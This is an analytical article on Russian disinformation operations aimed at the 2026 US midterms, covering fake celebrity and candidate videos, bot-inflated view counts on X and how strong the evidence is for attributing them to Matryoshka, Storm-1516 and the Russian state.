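Nobody seems to have documented a celebrity video on Telegram, TikTok, Bluesky, Facebook or YouTube. But another article in The Insider says Matryoshka usually launches short vertical videos on X, Telegram and Bluesky and in closed group chats at the same time. If the operators did the same in September, copies of the Julia Roberts clip may have been on Telegram without anyone reporting them. Copies in closed chats would be even harder to find, because outsiders can't search those chats.

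The evidence is also skewed towards X because that is where people looked. The Insider followed links from Antibot4Navalny to posts on X, and Lead Stories also started from posts there. Nobody seems to have published a comparable search of the other platforms. There is less reason to suspect copies on TikTok, Facebook or YouTube, which The Insider doesn't list among the network's usual outlets.

### How the operators distribute a clip

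The operators release five to ten clips a day at fixed hours, each under a minute long, according to 黃's summary of a report in *The Sydney Morning Herald*. The first celebrity videos fit that pace, at 16 in two days, or eight a day. This is much faster than in 2024 and 2025, when the count by CheckFirst and Reset Tech averaged between two and three pieces of content a day.

If the network released five to ten clips a day, it put out roughly 200 to 400 between early September and mid-October. Journalists and fact-checkers have described only about two dozen celebrity videos. Many others may have gone unnoticed, but the daily figure also includes smears against candidates and perhaps material for other countries. On 4 September, just as the American campaign was starting, *An old dog with no new tricks* (Maristany de las Casas, 2026) described the same network's work against German regional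 elections.

Reusing a template is one way to produce so many clips. On 22 September an account on X posted three clips about the musicians Fred Durst, Krist Novoselic and Damon Albarn, under the logos of ABC, CNN and CBS. They resemble the celebrity videos, but in the Durst clip an AI-generated narrator reports what the star supposedly said, and in the Novoselic clip captions do so over a slideshow. Lead Stories found that the Durst clip lasted 56 seconds and the Novoselic clip 61, and that all three ended with the same sentence about the offices at stake in November. The Durst clip also uses one fake as evidence for another by mentioning "similar calls" by Albarn and Sharon Osbourne.

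According to the timestamps in X's post IDs, the post with the fake Milano video went up at about 10:36 a.m. in New York (5:36 p.m. in Moscow) on 18 September, and the post about the three musicians at about 1:49 p.m. (8:49 p.m. in Moscow) on 22 September. Both times suit an American audience, but two posts are too few to confirm a fixed schedule.

Next, other accounts draw attention to the clip. The accounts still seem to swap roles, as they did in the network's early form. According to 黃, an account that spread a story one day returns with a new story the next. The Insider says the fake profiles pose as ordinary people, independent media outlets or think tanks, and produce dozens of posts a day. This fits with five to ten new clips, because several accounts can post the same clip and each can send it to many people.

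The 22 September post came from @HHGirlsTravelBB, a handle that resembles the name of a girls' basketball team. If Matryoshka's operators ran the account, the name would fit earlier findings that they hijacked dormant accounts or bought old ones.

The operators then tag news organisations in their posts and send fact-checkers bulk emails asking them to investigate. 黃 describes this as the network's general method. It isn't clear how many of those messages concerned the celebrity videos, or whether any prompted a published fact-check.

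### Why would the operators write to fact-checkers?

Sending a fake to the people most likely to expose it spreads the story through their debunking. Lead Stories put the campaign's full name, "All Democrats Are Criminals", in the headline of its article about Alyssa Milano, Rachael Harris and Sean Astin. APA's fact-check brought the story to an audience in Austria.

Fact-checking the clips also takes more work than making them. For the three clips in that post, Lead Stories had to trace the footage, search several news sites and archive the pages. Its article appeared six days after the post. By then, at the pace 黃 describes, the network would have released another 30 to 60 clips.

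A high view count makes the request more persuasive. Fact-checkers can't examine everything, and many give priority to claims that are already spreading, so a post with 200,000 views looks like a story they have missed. This could explain why the operators inflated the counts, though no leaked instructions or confession supports this explanation.

Journalists who report on the campaign can also be impersonated. Shalev reports that after Brandy Zadrozny of MS NOW exposed the campaign, fake clips circulated in which Zadrozny appeared to retract the story. Recorded Future warned in 2024 that media organisations and fact-checkers were almost certainly at persistent risk of impersonation by this network.

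However, the operators don't gain from every response. Someone who first sees a clip in a fact-check immediately learns that it is fake, and someone who saw it earlier can find the correction by searching. Journalists can also limit how much they help the operators. The Insider withheld its links to the posts to avoid spreading them. Lead Stories linked to the posts and to archived copies, which let readers check the evidence but also gave them access to the fakes.

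### What did Bloomberg find?

On 16 October Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of fake posts. Meduza reported that the network's posts on X showed tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of views. Some reached as many as 200,000 in the first hour, then stopped gaining views, and they drew almost no likes or reposts.

Antibot4Navalny reported the pattern of view counts jumping and then halting. Its method needs no special access, because X displays a view count under each post and anyone can record it repeatedly. Meduza and 黃 both relay the findings, but neither says how many posts the group followed or how often it checked them. So the evidence shows that this happened to some posts, but not how common it was.

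Bloomberg's findings cover the network as a whole. The article's opening, which Political Wire quotes, refers to posts "about celebrities and Democratic candidates" together, so the post that reached 200,000 views may have smeared a candidate without featuring a celebrity. The known celebrity posts contained two or three videos each, so even an accurate view count for a post wouldn't show how many people watched the fake Julia Roberts video.

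The figure of 200,000 is one group's observation, and its repetition in many articles can make it seem better supported than it is. The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), an AI-written comparison of 18 reports on the operation, notes that none of the outlets made the discovery and that they cite the researchers who did. But the observation is easy to make, and the group's earlier figures have held up when others checked them.

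Reports also differ in how firmly they state that the views were fake. According to 黃, the researchers thought bots had "very likely" produced them. Meduza says outright that the figures "are artificially inflated through fake engagement". That phrase is confusing, because engagement usually means likes, reposts and replies, which the posts lacked. The operators seem to have inflated little besides the views.

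### How view inflation works

A view on X is a very weak measure of attention. X adds one when a logged-in user sees the post, whether or not that person watches the video, and the same user can count more than once. To raise the number, an operator can program accounts to open the post, close it and open it again. To reach 200,000 views in an hour, the post needs about 56 views a second. A thousand bots could supply them if each one loaded the post every 18 seconds. (These numbers only illustrate the scale. Nobody has published how many accounts the operators used.)

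The people behind the videos might not need their own bots. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia that studies information warfare, tests how easily people can manipulate social media by buying fake activity. In its latest experiment, more than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 units of engagement across seven platforms, and the centre concluded that such services remain cheap and easy to obtain. Other bot operators can also join in for their own reasons. In November 2024, DFRLab found a Chinese bot network amplifying Russian fakes about the US presidential election. So finding bots under a post doesn't show who sent them.

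The timing of the views suggests that they came from bots. When a post spreads naturally, some of the first people to see it like it, reply or repost it, which brings it to others, some of whom do the same. Growth usually slows gradually, though it can pick up again when people in another time zone wake up or a popular account shares the post. A count that rises quickly to 200,000 and then stops looks more like the result of bots supplying a set number of views. Once the bots finish, the count barely changes because few real people are passing the post along.

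Bots explain both why the post stopped gaining views after an hour and why its first 200,000 views produced almost no likes. X might have stopped recommending the post at that point, but that wouldn't explain the lack of likes. A paid advertisement could bring many views and few likes, then stop when the money ran out, but nobody has reported that the network bought advertising for these posts.

X could settle how many people saw the videos, because it can see which accounts opened each post. Outsiders see little more than the total number of views. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, found that the evidence did not show that Ukrainian strikes on the Russian internet company Yandex had silenced Russian bots, as had been claimed. DiResta also warned that researchers' shrinking access to data was making such claims harder to check. X has suspended many of the accounts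 involved in spreading the videos, which makes it harder for outsiders to re-examine their posts.

The inflated view counts seem to be a change from early 2024, when even a fake that the operators had pushed hard could draw fewer than a thousand views. If the operators had spent the next two years learning to make videos people wanted to watch, likes should have risen too. Bloomberg called the result an "illusion of popularity" in a subheading reproduced in Drudge Retort's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts on Fake Videos Ahead of US* (2026).

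### How many real people saw the celebrity videos?

The published figures range from dozens to hundreds of thousands, mainly because they measure different things.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures | Which posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dozens | MS NOW, as quoted by Greenfield | Interactions, such as likes and reposts | The most popular posts in the celebrity campaign by about 11 September |
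| Tens to hundreds of thousands | Bloomberg, as reported by Meduza | Displayed views, including views by bots | The network's posts about celebrities and candidates |
| Up to 200,000 in an hour | Antibot4Navalny, through Bloomberg | Displayed views, including views by bots | The fastest-rising posts |
| A few thousand | *Mother Jones*, as reported by The Stochastic Parrot | Estimated real users reached | One post |

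MS NOW's figure is the only one in the table that clearly concerns the celebrity videos alone. Greenfield quotes MS NOW's statement that the campaign "hasn't gone viral" and uses it to mock the idea that such posts could affect an election. But dozens of interactions don't mean that only dozens of people saw the posts, because most people who see a post don't interact with it. MS NOW must also have counted before some of the first 16 clips were posted, because Greenfield's column was online by the morning of 12 September. Five weeks later, Bloomberg reported almost no likes or reposts, which suggests that engagement had not changed much.

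The *Mother Jones* estimate is closest to what most readers want to know, but it is also the hardest to assess. The Stochastic Parrot's summary gives the result without the method and doesn't make clear whether the post contained a celebrity video. The site is written by AI and could have garbled the original, so it is a weak source for an important number. Still, a rough calculation shows that the estimate is plausible.

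Bloomberg reported 200,000 displayed views, and MS NOW reported "a few dozen" interactions, which could reasonably mean 36. A hypothetical post combining these figures would have an engagement rate of 0.018%, or about one interaction per 5,600 views.

The fake post's engagement rate of 0.018% is a share of views, so it can't be compared directly with benchmarks based on followers. Rival IQ, a company that analyses social media, put the median rate for brands on X at 0.015% in its 2025 benchmark report, but it divides interactions by an account's followers, many of whom never see a particular post. For example, a brand with a million followers and 150 interactions on a post has a rate of 0.015%. If the post had only 30,000 views, its rate per view would be 0.5%, nearly 28 times that of the fake.

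The right comparison is with other posts' interactions per view, which vary widely with the subject and the audience. If the ordinary rate were between 0.5% and 1%, a post that 200,000 people had really seen would have drawn 1,000 to 2,000 interactions instead of 36. At that rate, 36 interactions would correspond to between 3,600 and 7,200 real views, which is close to the *Mother Jones* estimate.

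The true number of viewers could be lower if bots supplied some of the 36 interactions, or higher if people found the clips unconvincing and scrolled past without interacting. The agreement between the two estimates is therefore only mildly reassuring.

Even a generous estimate of the total views is modest. Ten documented posts of celebrity videos with 5,000 real views each would make 50,000 views, some of them by the same people. That total leaves out any posts nobody found and any copies on other platforms. It also includes people who couldn't vote, and nobody has reported how many of the viewers were Americans.

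News coverage may have brought the clips to more people than the bot network did. MS NOW is a national cable channel, and Bloomberg's story reached readers as far away as Taiwan. Those people learned of the videos as fakes, so they should be counted separately from anyone who saw a fake Sarah Jessica Parker on X and believed it was real.

### Did any large American account share a celebrity video?

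No published report names a real American account with a large following that shared one of these videos as genuine. Such accounts can greatly increase the number of people who see a fake. Linvill told NPR that Russian operations increasingly pay influencers who belong to the audience they want to reach and know what it likes to hear. In October, three X accounts with large followings shared a Storm-1516 smear, which then drew hundreds of thousands of views. The same NPR article mentions the celebrity videos but doesn't report that any accounts like these shared them.

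View counts on the posts Antibot4Navalny described stayed flat after the first hour, which also suggests that no popular account reposted them. A repost by a popular account would add only one to the number of reposts, so a low number doesn't rule one out. But the account's followers would then see the post, and its view count would start to climb again.

An influencer could still have downloaded a clip and uploaded it in a new post, which would have its own view count and no visible link to the original. The large accounts shared the Storm-1516 video in new posts, and researchers noticed within a day or so. A popular account that did the same with a fake De Niro video would probably have attracted attention too, especially after MS NOW's report in September prompted reporters and researchers to look for the clips.

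## What other fake videos were aimed at the midterms?

The fake videos came from more than one campaign, although reporters and politicians often speak of them as one. For example, two separate Russian operations targeted James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. Some of the celebrity videos mentioned him, and Matryoshka also posted a fake ABC News report about his private life. Storm-1516, the other operation, then made a video in which a supposed former student accused him of sexual assault. One post of that video showed more than 1.3 million views.

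The mistake can also make the fakes seem less important than they were. The few dozen interactions that Greenfield mocked were on the celebrity posts, not on Storm-1516's videos, which appeared more than five weeks later. Attribution gets mixed up too. Meduza's headline combined the celebrity videos with "U.S. intelligence says Russia is behind it", although its article credits the warning about those videos to Bot Blocker.

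American campaigns' own AI advertisements differ from these fake videos because their sponsors publish them openly. In March, Republicans published one in which an AI-generated Talarico reads out the real Talarico's old posts, according to PolitiFact. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, has also openly published AI videos, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

### Matryoshka's candidate smears

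The network's videos smearing candidates imitate short television news reports. 黃 describes one with the ABC News logo, which falsely claims that Talarico paid to subscribe to a model on OnlyFans, a website best known for sexual content. Another has the CBS News logo and falsely claims that the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, found eight undeclared properties belonging to Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia.

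The Talarico story may be an attack on his religious image. Paying for sexual content would make him look like a hypocrite because of his background as a seminarian, which the San Antonio Current says his Republican opponent also tried to use against him. The Ossoff story gives viewers two authorities to trust, a broadcaster and a government agency. It is also hard to check, because US law keeps individual tax records confidential. But that confidentiality is a good reason to doubt the story, since the agency doesn't normally announce its findings about a named taxpayer.

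These clips are even easier to make than the celebrity videos because the operators don't need footage of a famous person speaking to the camera or a convincing copy of anyone's voice. According to 黃, they put the stories together by editing and adding text, so a new smear needs little more than a different name, photograph and accusation.

The celebrity videos and the smears overlap a little, since the celebrity clip about Roy Cooper also targeted a particular candidate.

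### How many races did Matryoshka target?

Bloomberg found that the network had attacked Democrats in 29 of the 36 races for governor and 20 of the 35 for the Senate, according to 黃, who drew on *The Sydney Morning Herald*. The Chinese text says "29 Democrats among 36 candidates for governor", but the figures must refer to races, because there were 36 races and far more candidates. The figures are less certain than if they came straight from Bloomberg, because they passed through at least one other newsroom and a translation.

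If the count is right, the operators targeted Democrats in 49 of 71 statewide races, or 69%. The figures don't cover the House. They also describe all of the network's activity, so they may include candidates mentioned only in celebrity videos.

The network seems to have spread its effort thinly. Bloomberg, as quoted by Political Wire, wrote of "scores of other clips" making false allegations against Democratic candidates. If there were 100, that would average about two for each of the 49 candidates. A few candidates in close races probably had more, and others only one. A single clip could count as an attack on a race even if hardly any voters in that state saw it.

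Researchers cited by 黃 think the operators concentrated on Democrats because the party is more inclined to support Ukraine. They say Russian operators had put more effort into setting Americans against one another in earlier campaigns. Support for Ukraine is a plausible motive for attacking Senate candidates, who would vote on military aid if they won. That motive is less convincing for candidates for governor, who would have no such vote, yet the network covered a larger share of the governors' races (81%) than of the Senate races (57%). The operators may have wanted to damage the party's reputation everywhere, or they may have just worked through a list of candidates.

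### The fake retraction by Brandy Zadrozny

Matryoshka's operators may also have attacked the reporter who exposed them. Shalev blamed the network for the clips of Brandy Zadrozny seeming to retract MS NOW's story, and said they were already circulating on 17 September, within a week of the story's publication.

Shalev's article is the only known report of the clips. Nobody else seems to have described what the fake Zadrozny said, how many clips there were or which accounts posted them. Shalev probably misreported what the fake Sarah Jessica Parker asked viewers to do, so the article is not a strong source for details. It is still believable that the clips existed, because Russian operators had done something very similar before.

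In August 2025, a Russian campaign released a fake video alleging that the Moldovan authorities had paid NewsGuard €300 million to publish a report about Moldova. NewsGuard is an American company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. On 11 August, the campaign released a second fake video, styled as NewsGuard's rebuttal, in which the company supposedly said it had received "only 100 million Euros". The second video could lead viewers who doubted the first to believe that NewsGuard had admitted taking a smaller bribe.

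Unlike the celebrity videos, a fake retraction by Zadrozny would mainly matter to people who had already heard that those videos were fake, and could make them doubt the reporting. It would also be easy to disprove, because Zadrozny and MS NOW could both say they stood by the story.

### What is Storm-1516?

Published reports describe only two or three midterm videos by Storm-1516, compared with scores by Matryoshka, but one of Storm-1516's videos drew far more attention than anything Matryoshka is known to have posted. Storm-1516's claims often reach millions of views, according to Maitland and Lee (2025), who analysed NewsGuard's database of false claims about the war in Ukraine. They called it the most prolific and rapidly expanding of the Russian operations and wrote that it uses AI-enabled websites, deepfakes and fake accounts on X.

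During the 2024 presidential campaign, for example, Storm-1516 staged a video accusing Kamala Harris of injuring someone in a hit-and-run accident in 2011. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the video appeared on the website of a San Francisco television station that didn't exist. There was no evidence that the accident happened. Darren Linvill said at the time that the operation had come to rely on real people, rather than bots or fake accounts, to spread its videos.

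The best-known person connected with the operation is John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida who fled to Russia in 2016 after an FBI raid. In October 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, funded and directed Dougan, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT* (2025). The *Post*'s evidence included documents that a European intelligence agency had obtained. The European Union sanctioned Dougan in December 2025. When NewsGuard asked him about the operation in February 2026, he replied, "Storm? Never heard of it." He denies any link to the Russian government.

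The evidence linking Storm-1516 to military intelligence is therefore more specific than a general resemblance to other Russian propaganda. But none of these reports shows that Dougan had anything to do with the midterm videos.

### The Talarico video

On 20 October, the day after early voting opened in Texas, an account on X posted two videos of a young man speaking to the camera. The post said that Talarico, his language arts teacher, had sexually assaulted him in 2012 at Rhodes Middle School in San Antonio. The account used the name and photograph of a real person, Zyon Lewis.

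The makers built the story around true details. Talarico did teach English and language arts at that school from 2011 to 2013, and Lewis was in his sixth-grade class. Anyone who looked up Talarico's career would have found that the place and date matched.

Lewis gave the strongest evidence that the video was fake. In Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), published the next day, he said that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had never abused him. He called Talarico "a great teacher" and thought someone had used pictures and posts from his Facebook page to make "very bad AI". San Antonio police had no report of an assault, according to *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026).

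Lead Stories also ran the videos through an online detection tool, Hive Moderation, which rated them 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. Such tools often fail on material from social media, so these scores are weaker evidence than Lewis's denial, but flaws in the videos also suggest AI generation. The lips didn't fully match the words, the voice was monotone, and the man's body and the background stayed unusually still. That stillness suggests the makers may have animated a photograph, whereas Storm-1516 has more often filmed an actor and changed the face.

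Shalev gives the most detailed account of how the video spread. Someone created the X account in September and left it unused for about a month. Fifteen bots shared the video at once, and then a right-wing account with 185,000 followers shared it. By the next day it had more than 500,000 views.

NBC News, cited by Meduza, reported more than 1.3 million views for one post. That total may include people who opened the post after reading that it was fake. But fifteen bots can't account for that many views by themselves, and because large American accounts were involved, it's more likely that many of the viewers were real.

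### The same story about Tim Walz

Storm-1516 seems to have reused a plot from the previous election. On 16 October 2024, a man calling himself Matthew Metro posted a video accusing Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president and a former teacher, of sexually assaulting him in 1997. CBS News reported that a Matthew Metro had attended the school where Walz taught. The real Metro was not the man in the video, and he told *The Washington Post* that he had never met Walz.

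US intelligence agencies publicly attributed the allegations against Walz to Russia within a week. They said Russian influence actors "created and amplified" the content, which showed signs of manipulation consistent with Russian tactics (The Washington Times, 2024).

The plots are nearly identical. Both operations chose a Democratic candidate who had been a teacher, found the name of a real former student and posted an accusation of sexual assault in the second half of October. They differed mainly in how they made the videos. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media, thought the Metro video was a "cheap fake" in which a man impersonated someone else without AI. He concluded that AI had probably generated the Talarico video.

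In both years, using a real person's name helped expose the fake. Naming a real former student makes the accusation look credible to anyone who checks school records, but it also lets journalists call that person. An anonymous accusation would have been harder to disprove, but people might also have been more likely to ignore it.

### The Sherrod Brown video

Six days after the Talarico video, a fake news report imitating the local television station Cleveland 19 (WOIO) accused Sherrod Brown of sexually assaulting at least four women on his staff. Brown, a Democrat and former senator, was running against Senator Jon Husted in Ohio.

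Lead Stories' *FAKE Cleveland 19 Report* (2026) traced the opening of the fake to a genuine broadcast of 21 October, in which the anchor, Nichole Vrsansky, introduces a story about an attack advertisement in the race for governor. The fake begins with almost the same words, "Also breaking now", and shows the same time and temperature in the corner of the screen. An artificial voice then reads out the allegations against Brown, which it dates to between 2019 and 2024. The clip lasts a minute, and its makers had at most five days to produce it.

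Hive Moderation rated a nine-second sample of the audio 88.4% likely to be AI-generated. The sample came from the start of the clip and may include some of Vrsansky's real voice, which could explain why it scored lower than the Talarico videos. The original broadcast is better evidence, because anyone can compare it with the clip. Lead Stories also found no matching report on the station's website.

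The video misused the identities of several people who had worked for Brown, including Haya Akbik, a former intern whose picture appears in it. Akbik told the Associated Press that any claims the video attributed to her were "completely made up", according to the agency's report on MPR News, *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). "It's my name, it's my reputation," she said. The former staff member named in Lead Stories' transcript of the audio is someone else, so Akbik's name may have appeared only on screen or in posts about the video.

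Akbik and Lewis had less protection than the celebrities. Few people would believe that Julia Roberts had joined a political campaign if their only source was a badly lip-synced clip. Hardly anyone outside Akbik's circle would know whether she had accused Brown, and a search for her name could bring up the false story for years.

The earliest known post of the Brown video was by @X_Global_tv at 6:58 p.m. UTC on 26 October. @ROYALMRBADNEWS posted it more than seven and a half hours later. X removed the first posts of both the Brown and Talarico videos, but the Associated Press still found copies on 27 October, some with hundreds of shares.

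There may have been a third target. The Associated Press wrote about two candidates six days before the election. Five days later, *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), from the small outlet YAC News, counted three Senate Democrats.

### How strong is the case against Storm-1516?

The most useful evidence came from Linvill, who found that accounts that shared the new videos had also shared earlier material from Storm-1516, and judged that the videos were "likely" products of the same network. An account's history is harder to copy than a video's style, but it does not prove who made the clips, because an influencer who posts Russian fakes could also post one from another source.

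Graphika also attributed the Talarico video to Storm-1516, with "high confidence" and within a day, according to Shalev. Meduza, citing NBC News, reports that researchers at Clemson and at Alethea, a company that investigates online influence campaigns, reached the same conclusion. Their agreement makes a mistake less likely, but they all examined much the same public posts and may have relied on the same clues.

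NewsGuard attributed the Brown video to Storm-1516 based on its format and how accounts amplified it. The format is weak evidence, because a fake report with a real broadcaster's logo, genuine footage and an artificial voice could just as well be Matryoshka's work. The pattern of sharing distinguishes the two operations better. The Gnida Project, an anonymous research group, also blamed Storm-1516 about three and a quarter hours after the video's first known post, judging by the timestamp in the ID of the group's own post. The speed suggests the group was already watching the accounts involved.

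Farid examined the separate question of whether the videos are fake. He called the Brown video a "fairly low-tech fake" and said the Talarico one was "consistent with previous disinformation campaigns released close to Election Day". The second remark lends some support to the link with earlier Russian work.

### The three sets of videos compared

The table leaves out the supposed Zadrozny clips, because too little is known about them.

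| | Celebrity videos | Matryoshka's candidate smears | Storm-1516's videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Content** | Well-known performers seem to turn against Democrats | Invented scandals about individual candidates, such as Ossoff's "undeclared" properties | Invented accusations of sexual assault against Talarico and Brown |
| **Format** | Real footage with altered sound or added text, under a news logo | Short fake reports under the logos of ABC News, CBS News and others | A fake former student's testimony; a fake local newscast |
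| **Reach** | Perhaps a few thousand real people per post | Real audience unknown; bots inflated the network's view counts | More than 1.3 million displayed views on one post about Talarico; no published total for Brown |
| **Attribution** | Matryoshka, mainly because of the accounts that posted them | Matryoshka, according to Bloomberg's investigation | Storm-1516, "likely" according to Linvill; Graphika had "high confidence" about the Talarico video |

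## What ties the celebrity videos to Russia, and what did US intelligence say?

The evidence that Matryoshka accounts posted the first celebrity videos is fairly strong, though most of it comes from one research group. The evidence that the Russian state runs Matryoshka is more circumstantial. Mark Warner and Jim Himes said US intelligence agencies had reported a Russian campaign against Democrats, but neither lawmaker mentioned the celebrity videos in the remarks that NPR, Reuters and The Record published. Those remarks don't support the common claim that US intelligence blamed Russia for the videos.

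### Which accounts posted the clips?

The accounts are the best evidence of a link to Russia because they are the hardest to copy. Anyone can put a CNN logo on a video or reuse a public hashtag, but only someone who controls an account can post from it. If the account that posted the fake Sarah Jessica Parker clip in September had also posted a Matryoshka fake about a French politician in August, the same people probably ran both campaigns.

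Antibot4Navalny concluded that the accounts behind the first 16 clips belonged to the Matryoshka network, and The Insider wrote that links to the original posts confirmed this. But a link only shows that a post exists, when it went up and what else the account has posted. The Insider's journalists would also need to know which of the older posts came from Matryoshka, and they probably relied on Antibot4Navalny for that. They did know the network well, having published articles about its fakes on 5 August, 29 August and 8 September.

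Outsiders can't easily repeat the check, because The Insider withheld the links and X has suspended many of the accounts. The network also uses hijacked and purchased accounts, and two customers of the same seller could get accounts that look alike. A resemblance between accounts is therefore weaker evidence than an account's record of posting Matryoshka's fakes.

The later clips are easier to examine but have a weaker connection to the network. Lead Stories' *FAKE New York Times Videos Of Alyssa Milano, Rachael Harris, Sean Astin* (2026) identifies @jabussel as the account that posted those three clips and links to an archived copy of the post. Anyone with a list of known Matryoshka accounts could check whether @jabussel is on it, but nobody seems to have published such a check.

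### Do the timing, format and targets point to Matryoshka?

The timing shows coordination. The first 16 clips appeared within two days, and the two known posts of 18 September went up within minutes of each other. Unconnected pranksters are therefore unlikely to have made the clips, but an organised campaign from any country could have produced the same timing.

The campaign's start date is also suggestive. Matryoshka had targeted French and Swedish politicians in August and German ones in early September, and the first 16 American clips followed within days of The Insider's article about Germany. A network that moves from one election to the next would be expected to turn to the US midterms at about that time, but so would anyone else who wanted to influence them.

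The format is weak evidence because AFP and others had been describing Matryoshka's methods publicly since January 2024. Pro-Russian propagandists had also used American celebrities before without any known involvement by Matryoshka. DFRLab's *US celebrities unwittingly recruited to undermine Moldova’s president* (2024) describes a TikTok video from 26 September 2023 in which seven celebrities, including Lindsay Lohan, Dolph Lundgren and the rapper Xzibit, called for the overthrow of Maia Sandu, Moldova's pro-European president. The account that posted it was called @oleg_spb2. "SPb" is a common abbreviation for St Petersburg, but anyone can choose a Russian-sounding name.

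Eric Roberts appears in both the Moldovan video and the 2026 clips. The makers of the 2026 clips may have copied the earlier campaign, or the two groups may have found him independently while looking for actors who sell personal messages. The altered Cameo recordings about Zelensky that The Record described also date from 2023, and Microsoft attributed them only to a "Russia-aligned group". The format is therefore better evidence of pro-Russian propagandists in general than of Matryoshka in particular.

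The three clips about Fred Durst, Krist Novoselic and Damon Albarn all end with the same sentence, which tells viewers that Americans will elect the entire House, 35 senators and 36 governors in November, according to Lead Stories' *ABC, CNN and CBS Did NOT Report That Fred Durst, Krist Novoselic* (2026). American news channels would have little reason to end short items about rock musicians that way, so the writer may have been used to explaining American elections to foreigners, though a chatbot could also have produced the sentence. If it also appears in one of the first 16 clips, that would be good evidence that the same people made both sets, and more useful than a general resemblance.

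The targets and scripts are some evidence of a Russian motive. Matryoshka's targets that summer included Gabriel Attal in France and Friedrich Merz in Germany, both supporters of Ukraine, and the celebrity scripts accused Democrats of backing "the Zelensky regime". An American who wanted to hurt Democrats would more likely have focused on prices and immigration, but many Americans oppose aid to Ukraine, and one of them could have written the line about Zelensky.

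The format, schedule and targets are weaker evidence together than they might seem, because someone imitating Matryoshka would copy all three at once. Posting from the network's own accounts would be much harder for an imitator, so the case for linking the first 16 clips to Matryoshka is stronger than the case for the later ones.

### How many researchers reached this conclusion independently?

Far fewer independent sources tie the videos to Russia than the number of news articles suggests. MS NOW, The Insider, Meduza and Shalev all credited Antibot4Navalny with flagging the videos. Each article may add its own reporting, but if the group had misidentified the accounts, most of the articles would repeat the mistake.

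Darren Linvill of Clemson could be a second source for the attribution. Clemson researchers have studied this network closely, so he would be well placed to notice if the clips didn't belong to it. But Shalev writes that Linvill analyzed the operation without describing what he examined or found, so that sentence doesn't count as a separate attribution by Clemson.

Graphika's report of 21 September is better evidence of a Russian link. It describes the Parker and Roberts clips as the work of a "Russia-aligned" operation that was also targeting state elections in Germany. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue had described Matryoshka's work against German regional elections that same month. The two reports are consistent, and neither depends on The Insider's reading of the links.

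News organisations differed in how certain they sounded. Bloomberg, as quoted by Political Wire, wrote of "Russian disinformation operators" without qualification. AFP's fact-checkers wrote that the videos "appear to be the work of" Matryoshka, according to The Stochastic Parrot. AFP knows the subject unusually well, having published the first findings on Matryoshka with Antibot4Navalny in January 2024, according to Recorded Future. If AFP trusted the group enough to work with it and still wrote "appear", other outlets had little reason to be more certain.

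### What ties Matryoshka to the Russian state?

Even if Matryoshka posted all the videos, that wouldn't show who funds or directs the network. The labels used in the coverage don't make this distinction clear. Graphika's "Russia-aligned" means only that the content serves Russian interests. The Insider's "Russian-linked" is a little stronger but still vague. MS NOW called the operation "Kremlin-backed", and Bloomberg called it "State-backed" in a subheading reproduced in Drudge Retort's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts on Fake Videos Ahead of US Midterms* (2026). Those last two labels require evidence that the Russian government was involved.

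Part of that evidence is the network's three-year record of attacking Ukraine and the politicians who support it. It has done this in several countries and languages, with no obvious way of earning money from its posts. A state, or a contractor working for one, is a more plausible explanation for this than a private group of enthusiasts.

In 2024, Recorded Future also judged that Matryoshka "likely" shares organisational or operational similarities with other Russian operations such as Doppelgänger, known for publishing false articles on copies of real newspapers' websites. The US Justice Department seized 32 of Doppelgänger's domains in September 2024 and accused Russia's presidential administration of directing the companies behind it. If the same organisation ran both operations, the link between Matryoshka and the state would be strong.

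Recorded Future's evidence consists of overlapping techniques, similar audiences and signs that the operators had plenty of time and resources. It doesn't prove that the network shares an employer with another group, since two groups can also use the same techniques because they compete for the same contracts or because one copied the other. Microsoft's name for the network, Storm-1679, is provisional because of the same uncertainty.

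The case against Storm-1516 is more specific because it includes the documents that connected John Mark Dougan to Russian military intelligence. No comparable document about Matryoshka seems to have become public. News stories that describe the two operations one after the other can give the impression that the documents cover both.

In October, Volodymyr Zelensky suggested that Ukrainian strikes on Russian data centres had revealed where the bots were. "It's pretty clear where the bots were coming from," he said, according to a social media post reproduced on the Drudge Retort page. DiResta found that the available evidence did not show that the strikes had silenced Russian bots. Bots were still promoting the Storm-1516 video about James Talarico on 20 October, eight days after that post. If Matryoshka's accounts had all stopped posting when a particular building lost power, that would have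 been strong evidence of their location, but even a server in Russia might belong to a private company.

"Kremlin-backed" should always be a less confident claim than "posted by Matryoshka", because it also depends on whether the operators work in Russia and whether the state backs them. Suppose, for illustration, that someone is 95% sure that Matryoshka's operators posted a clip, 95% sure that those operators work in Russia, and 85% sure that, if so, the state backs them. The chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.85, or about 77%.

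State backing is still the most likely explanation. US intelligence agencies could strengthen the case because, unlike Antibot4Navalny, they can intercept messages and recruit informants.

### What did Warner and Himes describe?

On Tuesday 20 October, the office of Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, gave Warner and Himes a classified report. Both belong to the "Gang of Eight", the senior members of Congress who oversee the spy agencies and receive confidential briefings. They described the report as a "grabbag" of intelligence about foreign meddling, according to NPR's *Top 2 Democrats on Intel say they're preparing for Trump to claim* (2026). They met reporters on Capitol Hill the next day.

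Several outlets, including NPR, Reuters and The Record, covered that meeting, but their articles all rely on the same two people's descriptions of a report that the public can't read. Comparing the articles can confirm the quotations, but not the report's contents.

Landay (2026) writes in the Reuters article *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation* that Russia was waging the same kind of online campaign that US agencies had tracked in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Himes called it "the same old, same old". Warner said Russia was "going after Democrats", as it had before.

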